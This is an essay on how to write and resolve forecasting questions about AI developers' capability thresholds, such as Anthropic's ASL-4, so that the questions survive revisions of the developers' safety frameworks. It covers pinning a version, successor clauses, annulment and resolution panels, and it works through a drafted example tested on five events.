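There is some evidence that breaking questions up improves forecasts. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of their questions and had an AI agent write three to five smaller questions for each. Another model researched and answered these before a final forecast on the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the version with smaller questions did better in 94.4% of 10,000 random resamplings of the data. But the smaller questions were only meant to be informative and didn't have to form a chain. Answering them also added research, most of it done two days later, so the gain may have come from the extra information.

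A chain like this can also underestimate the chance of YES, because it leaves out other routes to that outcome. A developer might apply safeguards as a precaution to a model that lacks the capability, and a generous resolver might accept that as a report. If this happened in a tenth of the cases where no model reached the capability and the label survived, it would move 3 points from NO to YES. The price would rise from 30% to 35%, even though the chance that a dangerous model exists would not change.

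## How can a question be written and resolved so that it survives a revision?

Question writers can remove much of the doubt about how the resolver will rule by saying in advance what happens if a developer revises its framework. They also need to choose their verbs carefully. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. "Reach" is similarly ambiguous in "When will Anthropic reach ASL-4?", and Anthropic can also redefine or abolish ASL-4 while the question is open.

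### Pinning a version or naming a successor

A version-pinned question resolves by the text of one version of the framework, whatever the developer publishes later. This protects forecasters when a developer keeps a threshold's name but changes its meaning, as Anthropic did with automated research in July 2026. The writer can pin a question simply by copying the definition into the criteria. FutureSearch recommends copying criteria word for word, because a summary tends to lose the edge cases that decide close calls.

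Pinning a question to one version of a policy becomes a problem when the developer stops reporting against that version. Hedgehog pinned the Manifold market on the first ASL-3 system to version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had replaced that version seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, so it had no reason to announce whether the model met the 2023 definition. Pinning can also preserve a gap in the policy. In one earlier edition, Anthropic wrote that it was "currently working on defining" any further thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards. A question on ASL-4 pinned to that edition would have had no defined threshold to resolve against.

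A successor clause keeps the question tied to what the developer reports, but someone has to judge which new threshold matches the old one. Hedgehog made that judgement by hand in *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, which was also pinned to version 1.0. It published the judgement before the Opus 4 announcement, so nobody could accuse Hedgehog of aiming for a particular answer.

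*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes this as a choice between "front-loading" details into the rules and "back-loading" them to a procedure that settles them as needed. For questions about Anthropic, the deadline is a good guide to which is better. If the company keeps revising its framework at its pace since 2023, a three-month question has about an 85% chance of avoiding a full rewrite and a 62% chance of avoiding any change to a capability threshold. Over two years, these chances fall to 28% and 2%. A pin alone is reasonable for the three-month question, but the two-year question also needs a successor clause.

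Combining the two creates a problem if the successor is stricter than the original, as CB-2 is stricter than CBRN-4. Crossing CB-2 would justify a YES, but staying below it wouldn't justify a NO, so a cautious resolver would annul the question in that case, and it could never resolve NO. Metaculus warns against such questions because they are biased and create bad incentives. The writer has to either accept that a NO will refer to the stricter threshold or annul the question as soon as the rewrite comes out.

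### Saying which event counts

Writers can ask separate questions about whether the developer finds a capability in a model, whether it activates safeguards, and whether it announces that a threshold has been met. Under what appears to be version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic likewise assessed what the model could do separately from whether the safeguards were good enough. While upgrading the safeguards, it also assessed the model again to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

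The Risk Threshold Forecasting community put the capabilities on separate pages. Metaculus' *Date that Anthropic reports an AI reached CBRN level 4* (2025) covers CBRN, and another page covers the two AI research levels. This divides the same few forecasters among more questions. Each page has two or three people, so splitting the questions again by type of event could leave some with no forecasters.

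Stating whether precautionary and provisional designations count is easier, since it takes only one sentence. The Manifold user "cash" excluded them from a market on ASL-4 by requiring an announcement "without hedging". FutureSearch made the opposite choice and counted equivalent safeguards. Forecasters know what they are predicting under either rule. The disadvantage of the strict rule is that a developer can "treat" its models as dangerous for years without finding that they are, and the question will resolve NO the whole time.

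Question writers also need to say whether company-level statements count, which none of the 2025 questions did. FutureSearch had to infer from the words "a model crosses" that the November filing didn't count. According to its guide to writing criteria, the criteria aren't tight enough if forecasters spend their reasoning on what a question means. By that standard, FutureSearch's own question needs a sentence on company-level statements.

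### Annulment, waiting and fixed scoring dates

If a question states what would annul it, forecasters know in advance when they will get their stakes back or go unscored. Hedgehog's market on misuse and autonomy would resolve N/A six months after Anthropic adopted a policy of keeping its findings secret, permanently stopped developing AI systems, or closed down. Anthropic instead kept reporting but in different terms, which these triggers did not cover. On Metaculus, a trigger also has to override the site's policy of replacing an obsolete source. Suggested wording in the site's FAQ includes "If [this source] is no longer available, the question will resolve Ambiguously".

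The trigger should be something that traders can't cause or exploit. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, scammers made money on an old version of Augur, a prediction market platform, by creating invalid questions.

The main question's price doesn't show how likely annulment is, so a writer can add a second question on whether the developer will still use the threshold at the deadline. If that question is at 60% and the main one is at 30%, the chance that the main question resolves YES is 0.60 × 0.30 = 18%. Metaculus has a similar feature called a conditional pair, which shows the forecast for one question under each answer to another and annuls the branch whose condition isn't met.

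A waiting period gives the developer time to correct or settle a provisional statement. Hedgehog's six months would have been more than enough for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days. It didn't help with Opus 4, because Anthropic never published a final determination. A waiting period therefore needs a default answer in case the developer never settles the statement, and it delays everyone's scores.

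Writers can also close a question to forecasts early or score forecasts on a fixed date. The CBRN-4 question opened on June 25, 2025 and closes in 2036, but it has a "spot scoring time" of June 28, 2025. Metaculus can therefore score the forecasts that stood three days after opening, when everyone was reading the same edition of Anthropic's policy. Scoring on a fixed date makes forecasters easier to compare, but it gives them little reason to update later, and it doesn't help anyone decide how the question should resolve.

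### Panels and polls

Having a named panel resolve the question is the most flexible method, but it also takes the most resources. Metaculus reserves its Resolution Councils for questions that it thinks could be in the top 1% for impact, and it may replace a member who is unavailable at resolution. A panel can compare two thresholds, a comparison that won't be found in any of the developer's documents. It can also follow the purpose of a question when the literal wording would produce an absurd result.

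If a panel resolves the question, forecasters also have to predict the panel's decision, and even a careful judge may be unsure. In the bet on cultured meat in restaurants, the arbiter was privately still unsure that the final decision was correct. A panel on AI capabilities would also have incomplete evidence. METR had extensive private data for its review of Anthropic's risk report, but Anthropic could redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so a panel would at least know if something important was missing.

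Polls are easier to run, but traders who vote may have bet on the answer. Polls also help only with disputes the question writer foresaw, and Hedgehog's one-week poll didn't cover precautionary announcements. They work better for collecting objections than for making the decision.

### A rewrite of the ASL-4 question

The original question, as Manifold copied it from Metaculus, is about when Anthropic will reach or surpass ASL-4, "as reported by Anthropic". A writer could have published the following draft in late June 2025, when version 2.2 was in force. It replaces the open-ended date with a deadline, because a question without one can stay open for years after the developer abandons a label. It leaves out AI R&D-4, which required only ASL-3 security.

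The question "Will Anthropic report a capability that calls for ASL-4 safeguards by December 31, 2027?" can be written to survive a revision by splitting it into three questions that resolve separately. The finding question is whether Anthropic will state that it has determined that one of its trained models has reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. The safeguards question is whether it will state that it has put stronger safeguards in place because a model has reached either threshold, or because it cannot rule this out. The announcement question is whether it will state that either threshold has been met, by a model or by the company as a whole. Each resolves YES if Anthropic makes the statement in a dated document that it publishes or files with a regulator by 23:59 UTC on the closing date, and otherwise NO unless it is annulled. Both thresholds are defined by version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling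 Policy, with the full passages attached. CBRN-4 is the ability to "substantially uplift" the CBRN weapons work of a state with moderate resources and a team of relevant experts, and AI R&D-5 is "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Statements that Anthropic "cannot rule out" a threshold, or is provisionally treating a model as if it had reached one, count only for the safeguards question. For that question, Anthropic must connect the new measures to the threshold, and they must be finished, but they don't need the name ASL-4. Statements about overall progress or models not yet trained count only for the announcement question, even if they are based on expectations. If Anthropic renames, rewords or removes a threshold, a panel publishes a decision within 30 days on whether a later threshold is its successor, which requires that a model meeting the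 later threshold would very probably meet the attached definition. The questions then resolve by the successor. The panel removes a threshold that has no successor, and if it removes both, it annuls every question still open, with effect from the date of the new edition. It also annuls open questions if Anthropic adopts a policy of keeping these findings secret or stops developing AI models. A YES becomes final 60 days after the statement, unless Anthropic withdraws the statement during that time. The panel has three named members, none of whom may work for Anthropic or forecast on these questions, and it decides disputes by majority after a week for public comments. The platform scores the forecasts standing on September 30, 2025, and separately scores forecasts over the whole period.

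The announcement question should never have a lower probability than the finding question, because any statement that satisfies the finding question also satisfies the announcement question. The gap between the two probabilities is the chance that Anthropic will make only a company-level statement, which the original question's single probability did not show separately.

### Testing the draft on five events

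Three of the five events involve a different threshold or developer, so the test puts the relevant names into the draft. The threshold is CBRN-3 for Opus 4 and the named Preparedness level for OpenAI.

| Event | Finding | Safeguards | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 precaution, May 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's April 2025 framework: persuasion | Annulled | Annulled | Annulled |
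| OpenAI's April 2025 framework: CBRN, by the end of 2025 | No | Yes, from July | No |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open |
| OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, August 7, 2026 | Not yet; yes on September 1 | Yes | Not yet; yes on September 1 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, November 10, 2026 | No | Not yet | Yes, if the panel accepted the successor |

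The Opus 4 case is mostly straightforward. But Anthropic had decided in advance to put safeguards on its next model, partly for practice, so a trader could argue that they weren't in place "because" of the threshold. The panel should reject that argument, since Anthropic cited both practice and the threshold, but the draft has no rule for a company that acts for two reasons.

Applied to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the draft annuls the persuasion question within weeks and moves the CBRN question to the new biological and chemical category. The finding question then resolves NO for 2025, because OpenAI had only treated its models as High. The survey organisers resolved their version YES. Anyone who agrees with Epoch AI that GPT-5.2 met the old definition will think the draft's answer is wrong about the model. That answer accurately reflects what OpenAI was prepared to say, but no question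 in the draft covers what the model could do. Covering that would require a fourth question that lets the panel judge the capability itself.

**Version 3.0** would create a lot of work for the panel. The panel would have until March 26, 2026 to choose successors, but Anthropic published another reworded threshold a week after that date, and two more changes followed by July. The panel would probably accept CB-2 as the successor to CBRN-4. After that, the draft question would not count a model that greatly speeds up a state's production of a known chemical weapon. The question could still be resolved, but a NO would be less informative than it would have been in 2025.

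When applied to Astra, the wording separates the precaution from the finding, as intended. A strict reader might object that OpenAI was hedging when it wrote on September 1 that it "now believe[s]" the model meets the threshold. OpenAI dropped those words two days later, well within the waiting period.

The November filing is the hardest test. Anthropic named no model, so the finding question stays open. The six-week slowdown doesn't settle the safeguards question unless Anthropic links it to the threshold. The answer to the announcement question depends on whether the panel had accepted the July 2026 wording as a successor to AI R&D-5. Reasonable panels could disagree, because a company can meet that wording through expectations alone. Accepting it seems better, though, since the doubling test came from AI R&D-5.

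Even then, the YES would not become final until January 9, 2027. The delay is useful because, according to Zinner, the filing also says that Anthropic continues "to assess the underlying data". The draft's reference to documents filed with a regulator also matters, because Zinner found no separate announcement.

The draft still requires a judgement about successors. Its main improvement over the original is that the panel must make that judgement by early August, three months before it knows that the answer will decide the question. The test favours the draft in one respect, because the draft was written with all five events in view. It would probably do worse on something new, such as a government agency taking over the assignment of levels.

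### Repairing a question that is already broken

Most open questions have no such fine print, and their resolvers have to improvise. A sensible procedure has six steps.

1. **Archive both texts.** The resolver saves the edition in force when the question opened, the new edition, and any statement that might count. Zinner could show that Anthropic had deleted a sentence from its prospectus only by comparing successive filings.
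2. **Compare the thresholds in both directions.** Would a model that meets the old one meet the new one, and the reverse? The resolver should write down specific cases where the answers differ, such as help with a known chemical weapon.
3. **Publish a proposed reading.** It should say how the question would resolve after a finding, after a precaution and after no report at all. Covering all three makes it harder to adjust the rule once the answer is known.
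4. **Invite objections.** A week is better than the overnight notice that cash gave or Hedgehog's 24 hours, because the one trader who would spot a problem may not be watching that day.
5. **Decide.** Someone without a stake in the result should do this. If two readings remain equally good, the resolver should annul the question and open a new one with better wording.
6. **Record the reason.** Metaculus' *Question Template* includes an optional change log with a date, a username and a summary. A few lines of this kind would have cleared up why the AI Digest survey's organisers reversed their decision on CBRN.

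This is far more work than resolvers normally do. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert who resolved questions carefully with AI help took an average of 13 minutes per question. Comparing two editions of a safety framework could easily take an afternoon, so the full procedure makes sense only for questions that people rely on.

### Is it fair to clarify a question after people have bet?

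The objection to late clarifications is that they change the terms of a bet after traders have accepted them. Suppose a trader buys NO because the criteria require a finding, and the creator then announces that precautions also count. The trader loses money under terms that didn't apply when they bought.

Tradesports, an early prediction exchange, applied this view strictly in a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. The exchange resolved the market NO, and its spokesman said traders were "obligated to be familiar with the rules".

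But silence also favours one side. If a developer drops a label and the resolver says nothing, the question will probably resolve NO on a literal reading, which benefits people who hold NO. Silence also rewards traders who know the resolver's habits over those who know about AI. Someone will lose whatever the resolver chooses, but an early announcement at least lets everyone see the choice.

That reply is convincing only where the question's text doesn't cover the case. The survey question on CBRN had no rule for a new category, so the organisers could fairly have announced a mapping in May 2025. The missile market and cash's market on ASL-3 did have explicit requirements. A resolver who dislikes the result of a clear rule should still apply it, and write a better question next time.

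The timing of a clarification also matters. Metaculus scores forecasts for each day they stand, and forecasters can withdraw at any point and keep their scores for earlier days. A forecaster who withdraws as soon as an administrator clarifies a 600-day question has 5% of the period at stake if the clarification comes after 30 days, and 90% if it comes after 540. Manifold traders can leave too, but only by selling at a price that already reflects the clarification, so they have more reason to want an early one.

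Forecasters should also ask for a ruling as soon as they notice that a developer has published a new edition of its framework, even if the current ambiguity favours their own forecast. Metaculus demands stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open.
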